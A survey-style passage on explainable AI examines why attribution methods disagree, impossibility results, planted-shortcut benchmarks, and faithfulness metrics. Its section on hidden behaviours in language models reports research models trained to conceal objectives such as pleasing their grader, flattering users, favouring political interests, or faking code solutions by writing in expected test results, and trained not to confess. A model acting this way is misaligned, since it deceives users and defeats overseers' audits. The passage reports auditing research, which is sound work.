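Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, compared explanations of models that detect floods in satellite radar images. They altered one patch of the image at a time, varying the patches' size and shape and what replaced them. Some of the resulting heatmaps contradicted each other. Smooth water looks dark in radar images, so replacing a patch with the lowest pixel value can make it look flooded.

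Some methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), use conservation rules. LRP divides the output among the units of the previous layer and repeats this back to the input, keeping the total constant. One version passes credit only to units that pushed the output up, and it can give different scores for two networks that have the same output for every input. For example, one network can calculate the maximum of two inputs as x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂), and another as x₁ + max(0, x₂ − x₁). When x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the inputs' scores are (2, 1) for the first network and (3, 0) for the second.

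Explanations can also differ because they come from different models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, a 2026 study of 20 datasets, compared explanations from pairs of models that made the same prediction. In 76.8% of the pairs, at least one of the top three features was different, and 8.0% had none of the top three in common. This is a different problem from the one Krishna and colleagues described, because two models can make the same prediction in different ways, and a faithful method should then give different explanations.

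### Warning sign or different question?

Schlegel and Hänsch treat strong disagreement as a warning not to trust a single explanation without further checks. The advice is sound, but it would apply to nearly every prediction in a dataset like the news sentences, so disagreement is a poor way to find the bad explanations.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, are less concerned about disagreement. They argue that the methods mostly measure different things, and that the main cause of disagreement is the baseline, the reference value from which a feature's contribution is measured. In one of their simulations, a feature with an average value of 2 simply adds its value to the output. Its average contribution is about 2 when the baseline is zero and about zero when the baseline is the feature's own average, although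 the model is the same.

They then trained networks on simulated data with known effects and correlated each feature's scores with its true effects. Shapley-based methods did well throughout, as did Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with the feature averages as the baseline. Plain gradients did badly, with correlations scattered around zero for continuous features. But a method that divides up a prediction poorly can still identify which features matter. In a further simulation, where half of 20 features had no effect, gradients picked out the relevant half almost perfectly when the effects were linear.

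These simulations understate how much methods disagree in practice. The data had no correlated features and no interactions, where one feature's effect depends on another. The simulations also measured agreement by correlation, which ignores constant shifts. In a model that only adds up separate effects, changing the baseline just shifts each feature's scores by a constant, so the measure could not detect a difference in baseline.

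*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) identifies interactions and dependence between features as the two sources of disagreement. In its example, the output includes the term 3x₁x₂, where x₂ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. x₁ scores zero if x₂ is unknown, because the two cases cancel, and 3x₁x₂ if x₂ is known. The paper proposes splitting the data into regions and explaining the model separately in each. Where x₂ is always 1, both calculations give 3x₁. Similarly, where x₁ is always above 2 and x₂ always below 2, the max model's output is just x₁, so Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree. Splitting the data removes the disagreement without changing the model, but the new scores describe x₁'s effect within a region rather than across the whole dataset.

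Sarpong and Commey propose a protocol for investigating a disagreement before drawing any conclusion from it:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output, such as the score for one diagnosis, and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Rerun each method with a larger computing budget to measure its approximation error.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if everything in the first three steps matches.

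Most of the conflicts in Krishna and colleagues' study would fail at the second step. Integrated Gradients uses a baseline, unlike the plain gradient, so there was little reason to expect the two methods to produce the same ranking.

A disagreement can reveal something about the model even when the methods take different paths. Sarpong and Commey therefore go too far with their stricter principle, that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. If a model only adds up separate functions of its features, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with the same baseline must give identical scores. This follows from results that Taimeskhanov and Garreau proved in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025). The gap between (3, 0) and (2.5, 0.5) therefore shows that the max model's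 two features interact. *XALIGN*, a 2026 tool for comparing explanations, is similarly based on the idea that disagreement is a source of insight into the model. Identical scores don't rule out an interaction, however. With the baseline (0, 2), the two methods give the same scores even though the features still interact.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

If every method has its own question, a user could pick a well-behaved method and rely on it alone. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on what that user can learn. Surveys tend to paraphrase the result loosely. Sarpong and Commey, for instance, describe it as showing that no method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once, so that disagreement is unavoidable. The theorem actually concerns what a score implies about the model's behaviour near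 the input, and it has these premises:

- The method is complete (its scores add up to the change from the baseline's average output) and linear, which here means that if the model only adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends on its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.
- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
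- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a simple piecewise linear function outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

Suppose the user wants to know whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output, and answers by applying some rule to the scores. Let specificity be the rule's lowest chance of being right over all models where the output rises, and sensitivity its lowest chance over all models where it falls. Then, for every possible rule,

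sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss also achieves a total of 1.

Models with a single feature, x, can show why methods disagree. The input is x = 1 and the baseline is x = 0. The first model is f(x) = x. The second rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.2 as x goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. A third model could have the same outputs at the baseline and the input but be flat around x = 1, and the feature would still score 1.

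The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every model in a rich class. It doesn't show that the scores are wrong as a way of dividing up f(x) − f(x′), or that most trained networks behave like the second model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested how well each method could tell whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image test was hard because it treated single pixels as features.

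Several routes remain open. The plain gradient answers questions about sufficiently small changes perfectly, and for linear models most methods work. Users can also skip attribution and query the model directly. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, then n random checks within a distance δ will detect a change of size ε with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and will never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five checks of one feature give a 92% chance of detection. The cost rises steeply when several features change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 checks for ten features. That would be feasible for the metal token on an X-ray if the user already suspected it, but not for every possible group of pixels.

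The 2023 paper *Sum-of-Parts* proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for methods that score features in groups.

### Training the disagreement away

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, changed the model instead of the methods. They trained networks to predict accurately and, at the same time, to have similar explanations from the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Training minimises

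(1 − λ) × prediction error − λ × [μ × Spearman correlation + (1 − μ) × Pearson correlation]

where both correlations compare the two sets of scores, λ sets the importance of agreement, and μ divides the weight between ranks and raw values. (The published formula has a plus sign before the second λ, which must be a slip, since it would reward disagreement.)

On a California housing dataset, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods rose from 87% to 96% on new data. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was used in training, rose from 56% to 79%. On an electricity dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

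Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether consensus training had made the methods agree on meaningless explanations. They added random features with no predictive value and counted how often at least one ranked among the top five. For LIME on the electricity data, one did in 11.8% of explanations after ordinary training and 9.1% after consensus training, compared with over 98% for random scores, so the explanations still contain some information. But a method can rank random noise low and still get the order or sign of the real features wrong, and the interviewees cared about both.

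The networks also became closer to linear, which makes sense because a model probably doesn't curve much along the path if its gradient at the input equals the average gradient along it. Near-linearity doesn't fully explain why the methods agreed more, though, because another training technique made the networks similarly linear but barely improved agreement.

Training for agreement may be worthwhile for someone building a new model, since it gives up a little accuracy for a model that is easier to describe. It doesn't help anyone who has to explain a model already in use, because it produces a different model. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that consensus could act as a sanity check, but once training has rewarded two methods for agreeing, their agreement is expected and no longer works as a test. They acknowledge that consensus doesn't in itself make a model more interpretable, and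 they didn't test whether people make better judgments with the model's explanations.

### Why agreement proves so little

Two witnesses who tell the same story are more convincing if they haven't spoken to each other. Attribution methods are rarely independent in this way. Taimeskhanov and Garreau showed that any method with three common properties (completeness, linearity, and a zero score for features that never affect the output) gives

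score = gradient × (input − baseline) + remainder

If the method also responds smoothly to changes in the model, the remainder is at most LdM/2, where d is the number of features, M is the model's greatest curvature, and L limits how much the scores can change when the model changes. For a nearly linear model, all such methods must therefore give almost the same scores. Their agreement follows from the properties their designers chose, so a second method adds almost no evidence to the first.

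Methods that use the same baseline can also miss the same features. If a pixel has the same value in the image and the baseline, Integrated Gradients multiplies its gradient by zero, and a Shapley calculation with that baseline replaces the pixel with an identical one. Both methods give the pixel a score of zero, however much the model depends on it. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, so a black baseline lowers scores across healthy lungs in both methods.

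Bilodeau and colleagues' proof contains an even stronger result. For any behaviour near the input and any score for the feature, some model in the class has that behaviour, and every complete and linear method gives the feature that score on that model. These methods could therefore agree exactly, and a user would still not know whether raising the feature would raise the output.

The max model shows a mild case. Its output stays the same for any value of x₂ up to 3, but with the baseline (0, 2), Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give x₂ a score of −0.5. A user could take that score to mean that x₂ is holding the output down.

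The correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP on photographs needs the same caution. KernelSHAP follows much the same procedure as LIME and differs mainly in its choice of weights, so the correlation shows that the weights made little difference on those photographs. If hiding a segment changes the classifier's output for reasons unrelated to the segment's content, both methods will pick up the same error.

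## Can a method find something that is known to be there?

Because agreement between methods proves little, researchers also compare explanations with a known answer. The DNA study did this with known binding sites, but nobody could be sure that the models used those sites. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by planting the structure themselves.

| Test | Who knows the answer | What counts as a hit | What the answer describes |
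|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | the person who wrote the program that generates the data | high scores on the features that carry information | the data |
| Shortcut planted in real images | the researcher who edited the images | high scores inside the edited area | the model, if it demonstrably uses the edit |
| Expert annotation | a specialist, such as a radiologist | overlap with the area the specialist outlined | the subject matter |
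| Behaviour trained into a language model | the researcher who trained the model | an investigator names the behaviour | the model |

The tests are listed roughly from least to most realistic. Most of the arguments about them concern the last column. A model can fail to use a pattern that is in the data, or use a feature that carries no information about the target it has to predict.

### The suppressor example

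Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, show how this happens with only two features. Let the target z be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let η be random noise:

x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

model = x₁ − x₂ = z

Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The best classifier that sees only x₁ is right 69% of the time, and one that sees only x₂ is right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The model that sees both is always right. x₂ is a suppressor, meaning that it tells us nothing about the target by itself, but the model needs it to remove the noise from x₁. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. A model then needs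 the patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusual.

If z = 1 and η = 3, the input is (4, 3) and the output is 1. With the average input, (0, 0), as the baseline, the scores are:

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, ignoring sign | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | −3 |
| Shapley values, interventional | 4 | −3 |
| Removing one feature | 4 | −3 |
| Shapley values, conditional | 0.88 | 0.12 |
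| Covariance with the output | 1 | 0 |

Only the last method gives x₂ a score of zero. It measures each feature's covariance with the model's output across the whole dataset. The output is z, and the noise in x₂ does not covary with z.

A faithful method has to credit x₂ because changing it can flip the prediction. If x₂ rises from 3 to 6 while x₁ stays at 4, the output falls from 1 to −2. The credit can also be large, so keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem. If x₂ recorded only a third of the noise, for example, the model would have to calculate x₁ − 3x₂, and the uninformative feature would have the larger weight. Anyone who takes a high score to mean that a feature is related to the disease will be wrong about x₂, even though the score describes the model correctly.

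Haufe and colleagues question whether such a model "uses" x₂, because its output is statistically independent of x₂. The answer depends on what kind of change is considered. If the noise itself changes, both features change together and the output stays the same, but if only the recorded value of x₂ changes, so does the output. If a broken sensor always reported x₂ as zero, the model would have only x₁ to work with, and its accuracy would fall from 100% to 69%.

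### True to the data or true to the model

Several benchmarks use suppressors to test attribution methods. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) uses synthetic images in which the informative features are tetrominoes, shapes made of four squares, whose positions are known. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) uses a simpler linear problem and reports that many popular methods perform poorly. Both count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, so crediting a suppressor is a false positive. A method would therefore be penalized even if it credited a suppressor because the model uses it. A low score shows that a method is a poor guide to the data, but the method may still describe the model accurately.

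Whether an improvement on these benchmarks is useful also depends on what the explanation is for. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces a method that transforms the weights of a local linear explanation, such as LIME's, to reduce the credit that suppressors get. The method did better than the others on XAI-TRIS. A biologist looking for genes related to a disease would want this correction, but an engineer who needs to know which faulty input could change a prediction would not.

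Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between the two kinds of Shapley value should depend on the application, and they compare the two in two settings. In the first, a model predicts whether loan applicants will default, and each applicant may set the features with the highest scores to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when applicants followed the interventional scores. This result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average.

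In the second, more informative setting, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. The same property would mislead someone who wanted to know which features the model uses. In a model of mortality that did not include body mass index, the conditional scores still gave it some importance.

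Haufe and colleagues go further than Chen and colleagues, arguing that a method must avoid crediting suppressors to be useful for any common purpose of explanation, including finding faults in a model. This goes too far, as the broken sensor example shows. Haufe and colleagues themselves mention a developer who wants to remove every feature the model doesn't use, and who therefore needs a list of all the features it does use, including suppressors. Their argument is much stronger for scientific discovery, where a researcher might spend years studying a feature that only cancels noise.

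### A shortcut planted in photographs

To test whether an explanation is true to the model, researchers need a model that provably relies on a known feature. Adding a watermark to every positive image isn't enough, because the model may ignore the watermark and use the real content. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth et al., 2021) criticised an earlier test for this reason. The test used pictures of dogs and birds with telltale backgrounds and assumed that the models relied on the background, but models could reach high accuracy from the animal alone.

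Their solution was to make the real content useless. They took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random. Then they edited part of every image that now had a positive label, by adding a watermark, blurring it, adding noise, or changing its brightness or hue. If each label survives with probability r and otherwise flips, a model that ignores the edit can expect an accuracy of at most

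max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, this is 50%. Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained 100 models, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy on new images, so these models must have learned the edit. The researchers measured a hit as the share of the total score, ignoring signs, that fell inside the area they had edited:

share = Σ |scoreᵢ| inside the area ÷ Σ |scoreᵢ| over the whole image

None of the methods consistently reached the nearly 100% expected of a good method. SHAP did best, putting 69% of its score on areas that covered 40% of the image on average, where a random heatmap would have put 40%. The methods often detected a watermark when it was present but missed the importance of its absence, which the model used to classify an image as negative. Only SHAP showed the expected rise as the models became more accurate during training, and only for watermarks.

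The suppressor example suggests that 100% is too strict for some of these edits. To tell whether someone has brightened part of a photograph, a model may need to compare that part with the rest. The rest is unrelated to the label, but it shows how bright the photograph was originally, just as x₂ shows how much noise is in x₁. A faithful method could therefore put much of its score outside the edited area. This reasoning applies less to a watermark, which a model can recognise by its shape.

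Zhou, Booth and colleagues also planted a shortcut in beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. They then looked at attention weights, which a network uses to combine information from different words and which some researchers read as explanations. The model was over 97% accurate, yet the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, got only 8.6% of the attention. Their share averaged 10.3% over 11 training runs. Models that first select a few words and then classify the review from those words alone did far better. Nearly all of them picked out the articles almost perfectly, but they made more mistakes when half of each review contained articles unrelated to the label.

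In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted shortcuts, in the form of telltale words, in text for two kinds of language network. Some of the most popular configurations of attribution methods did badly at finding even simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked very well for BERT, a widely used language model. A method's record on one kind of model or shortcut is therefore a poor guide to its performance on another.

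### Shortcuts the user doesn't know about

In these tests, the person scoring the heatmap knows where to look, but someone inspecting a new medical model usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation using hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs. They trained models on images in which a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background was associated with one class.

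To test whether each model relied on its signal, they added the signal to images that the model had put in another class. They counted the model as relying on the signal if more than 85% of these images moved to the class associated with it. In the normal models used for comparison, no signal moved more than 10% of images. They compared heatmaps using a standard index of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the similarity between each method's heatmap of a tagged image and an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the network.

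| Images | Does the model rely on the tag? | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | yes | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays | no | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs | yes | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | no | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the methods marked the tag almost as strongly in models that ignored it as in models that relied on it, and the plain gradient marked it more strongly in the models that ignored it. The "yes" rows alone would therefore make the methods look more successful than they were. A user who saw the tag highlighted would have learned very little about whether the model relied on it. For the blurred background, all four methods performed poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

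Adebayo and colleagues also compared heatmaps of ordinary, untagged images from the two kinds of model, to see whether they showed any sign of the shortcut. For three of the methods the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. But two normal models trained separately may also produce different heatmaps, so we can't tell from this number whether the shortcut caused the difference. A user with only one model also couldn't make this comparison.

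The study also included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Only some received a warning about possible shortcuts. Besides SmoothGrad heatmaps, the explanations included TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to a concept the user names, and a list of the most influential training images.

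People who saw only predictions gave the classifier with a shortcut a median rating of 4, with or without a warning. Without a warning, people who saw explanations gave it a median of 3, whichever of the three explanations they saw. With a warning, the median was 2 for people who saw TCAV and still 3 for those who saw either of the other explanations. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who had no warning. That is fair if success means rejecting the model. But unwarned people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the sound classifier a median of 4 and the one with a shortcut a median of 3, so the explanations may have made them a little more suspicious.

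Later studies changed the design. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that works for all types of explanation and argues that some types may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines heatmaps from many images and reports that this reveals planted shortcuts even when they appear in only a small fraction of the images. A user is more likely to notice a pattern in such a summary than in a few heatmaps chosen by eye. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a test that places a coloured block in 0% to 100% of the training images in each class, in steps of 10%, and trains a new classifier at each level. As the classifiers come to depend on the block, a good method should give the real content lower scores.

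The false alarms also affect how to interpret a well-known success from 2019, when Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation to a classifier of horses and cars and saw a photographer's watermark in the heatmap. They found that the watermark was specific to one class. Many researchers concluded that such heatmaps systematically reveal what a model has learned. *Feature salience* (2026) disputes this, arguing that methods respond to how conspicuous a feature is, not to how informative it is. Haufe and colleagues describe a controlled study in which methods highlighted certain image features whether they were informative, irrelevant or absent from the training data. If so, a heatmap can suggest that a watermark is worth checking, but confirming that the model uses it requires a test like DeGrave and colleagues' marker swap.

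### What a miss can mean

Expert annotations allow tests on real images. A radiologist outlines the diseased area, and the score is the overlap between the outline and the brightest part of the heatmap. Zhou, Booth and colleagues point out that a good match supports only the plausibility of an explanation.

Suppose the heatmap misses the outlined area. There are three ways to read this:

- The model never learned the structure. It may rely on a hospital's metal token instead.
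- The method missed the structure, although the model uses it.
- The annotation is wrong or incomplete. The radiologist may have outlined the wrong area, or the model may have found a real sign of disease that doctors don't know about.

Haufe and colleagues emphasise the last possibility because it could lead an expert to reject a correct explanation. They add that experts may adapt their judgment to a wrong explanation. Wilming and colleagues worry that a pathologist will look for familiar patterns in a heatmap and ignore the rest. More annotations would not remove these errors if the experts share the same beliefs.

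The tests differ in how many of these readings they leave open. Zhou, Booth and colleagues ruled out an untrained model by randomising the labels and requiring high accuracy, and they knew what they had edited, so a miss on a watermark counts against the method. Adebayo and colleagues similarly added the tag and counted how many predictions changed. With synthetic data the annotation is correct, but a network may still solve the problem in an unexpected way. With expert annotations, as with the SP1 and TBP binding sites, all three readings remain open until someone changes the annotated structure and checks whether the prediction changes. Making that change is much harder for a lung disease than for a few letters of DNA, since a realistic X-ray of the same patient without the disease rarely exists.

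### Hidden behaviours in language models

For language models, the known answer is usually a behaviour, and the method is tested by whether an investigator can discover it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to please the system that graded its answers during training and to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model. Three found it, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders. The result was encouraging, but it concerned one model and four teams, and a team can't repeat the test once it knows the answer.

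Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the test many times. They trained 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. There were four models for each behaviour because the researchers combined two ways of instilling it with two ways of teaching the model not to confess:

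- **Instilling the behaviour:** the model learned either from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or from 40,000 invented documents that described it.
- **Preventing confessions:** the model learned either from discreet answers alone or from discreet answers together with confessions marked as bad examples.

All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama model, so an investigator's failure can't mean that the behaviour was missing.

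The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and another language model counted the run as a success if any of them described the behaviour. The investigator examined each target model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
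| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Making the target write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the target's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the answers. The three best tools don't use the target's internals.

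Tools that use internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had seen only discreet answers. The most useful tools were activation oracles, language models trained to describe another model's activity in words, and one form of steering, which adds a chosen pattern to that activity. On models that had also learned from bad examples, the internal tools made the agent slightly worse. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any of the four types of model.

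Interpretability tools did help in some cases, but not in all. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features for AI governance and criticism of government suggested what to ask. With activation oracles, it succeeded in 14 of 16. Another model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, which was a good clue, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

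A tool that surfaces evidence therefore doesn't necessarily help an investigator succeed, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. This means that showing a tool's output contains the answer isn't enough to show that the tool works. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could continue raw text, it never did so. Sometimes the tool distracted the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and often pursued ideas from the summaries that led nowhere. The researchers expect that more capable agents may narrow the gap.

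The scoring is also generous. A run with one correct guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success, even though an auditor who had to act on the report would care about all ten.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) relies on a different idea, that a model should quickly relearn a behaviour it already has. The researchers took five models with different hidden behaviours and trained a small part of each on examples of every behaviour in turn. For four of the models, adjusting 5% of the parameters brought out the hidden behaviour about as often as adjusting all of them, but only when the examples matched that behaviour. The fifth model was meant to be lazy, completing only some of the items in a task. All five models struggled to learn laziness, including this one, which could mean that the method failed or that the original training hadn't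 worked well. An auditor using this method also has to think of the right behaviour to try, much as a TCAV user has to name the right concept.

### Is planted structure too easy to find?

A planted shortcut is often simpler than one a model learns on its own. The hospital tag in Adebayo and colleagues' images was in one place, while Zech and colleagues found that most regions of a real chest X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital. For language models, researchers have measured how much the planting process itself reveals about what was planted.

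In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that they or other researchers had trained on narrow topics. They ran each model and its original version on random web text and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first five tokens (words or pieces of words). This difference revealed the planted topic even though the text was unrelated to it. When they added the difference to the activity of a model trained on false facts about baking, the model answered unrelated requests with text about cakes. An AI agent given these results identified the general topic more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times better.

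Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace appears because the models overfit to training examples that all concern the same thing. When they mixed unrelated text into the training data, most of the trace disappeared. A harmful tendency that emerged from a broad mixture of training data might therefore leave no such trace.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) then tested how much the training recipe matters. They trained 61 small models to believe false facts about cakes, prefer Italian food, or mention submarines in military contexts. They used seven recipes and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a method might find a quirk more easily just because the model showed it more often. The most realistic recipe worked the quirk into the data for one stage of the model's normal training,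 instead of adding it afterwards.

Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time with the realistic recipe. The researchers trained another 96 models on the ordinary answers of models that already had a quirk, and for these the average was 16.3%. Diluting the training data with unrelated examples had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons, the oracles did clearly worse in two, clearly better in two and about the same in four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' finding, so adding unrelated data doesn't reliably make a test realistic. The methods did best when they could compare the model with its original version, which an auditor may not have.

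The objection is therefore sound, at least for these methods. A method that finds a behaviour planted by one recipe may miss the same behaviour planted by another, so its success is weak evidence that it can find behaviours nobody planted. Failure on the easy models still counts against a method. The evidence on realistic planting comes from three harmless quirks in models with about one billion parameters, and even the realistic recipe changed only one stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours from earlier stages to be even harder to find, but they haven't tested this. They recommend that benchmarks use many recipes for each behaviour and report how often each model displays it.

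## Does an attribution show what the model relies on?

Ordinary models have no planted shortcut to look for, so researchers often use perturbation tests, which change the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure the effect on the output. The deletion curves in the DNA study are one of many examples. Dembinsky and colleagues collected evaluation metrics of all kinds from 362 publications, sorted them into 41 groups, and found no consensus on which to use.

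### What the tests measure

Two common tests use the set R of features that an explanation names. With f as the probability of the predicted class,

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

If the model depends on R, removing R should lower the output, so a high comprehensiveness score is good. If R is enough to support the prediction, f(R alone) should be close to f(x), so a low sufficiency score is good. (*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls comprehensiveness "sensitivity".) An explanation that names every feature gets a perfect sufficiency score and usually a high comprehensiveness score, so comparisons are fair only between explanations that name the same number of features.

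Deletion and insertion curves avoid choosing one cut-off. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, write them as averages over the first L steps:

deletion = (1/L) × Σₖ f(x without the top k features)

insertion = (1/L) × Σₖ f(the top k features alone)

As in the DNA study, low is good for deletion and high is good for insertion.

Infidelity tests the scores themselves and not only their order. In its simplest form, the tester removes random sets of features, adds up the removed features' scores to get a predicted change, and compares this with the actual change:

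infidelity = average of [predicted change − (f(x) − f(x without the set))]²

### When either of two features is enough

The toy pneumonia score follows the rule that the output is 1 if feature a or feature b is present, and 0 otherwise. Suppose both are present and an attribution names only a. Removing a leaves the output at 1, so comprehensiveness is 1 − 1 = 0, as if a did not matter. Keeping only a also leaves the output at 1, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, which is a perfect score. The table adds two other explanations and includes infidelity, calculated over three equally likely removals (a, b, or both).

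| Explanation | Scores for a and b | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Infidelity (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Names a and b | ½, ½ | 1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Names neither | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

Naming only a is no better than naming nothing on comprehensiveness, but as good as naming both features on sufficiency. No pair of scores has zero infidelity, because removing either feature alone doesn't change the output but removing both changes it completely, and additive scores can't match this pattern. The best pair is (1/3, 1/3), with an infidelity of 1/9.

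A deletion curve partly fixes the problem. Suppose we add a third feature, c, that the model ignores. Deleting the features in the order a, b, c gives outputs of 1, 0 and 0, an average of 1/3, while the order a, c, b gives 1, 1 and 0, an average of 2/3. A lower average is better, so a method does better if it ranks b second. But an attribution with a nonzero score only for a scores b and c both zero, so its result depends on how the software breaks the tie.

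Two tests can also rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model's output is 0.8 if a and c are both present, plus 0.2 if b is present, and all three are present. Removing a lowers the output by 0.8 and removing b lowers it by 0.2, so a is the better single-feature explanation by comprehensiveness. But a alone produces 0 and b alone produces 0.2, so b is better by sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can all conflict with one another in this way.

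Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because "the model relies on a" has several meanings, not because of measurement error. It might mean that the prediction would fall without a, that a is enough to support the prediction, or that a's score predicts how much the output will change. They sort eight published criteria into three groups along these lines, and conclude that the choice between them should depend on what people will use the explanation for.

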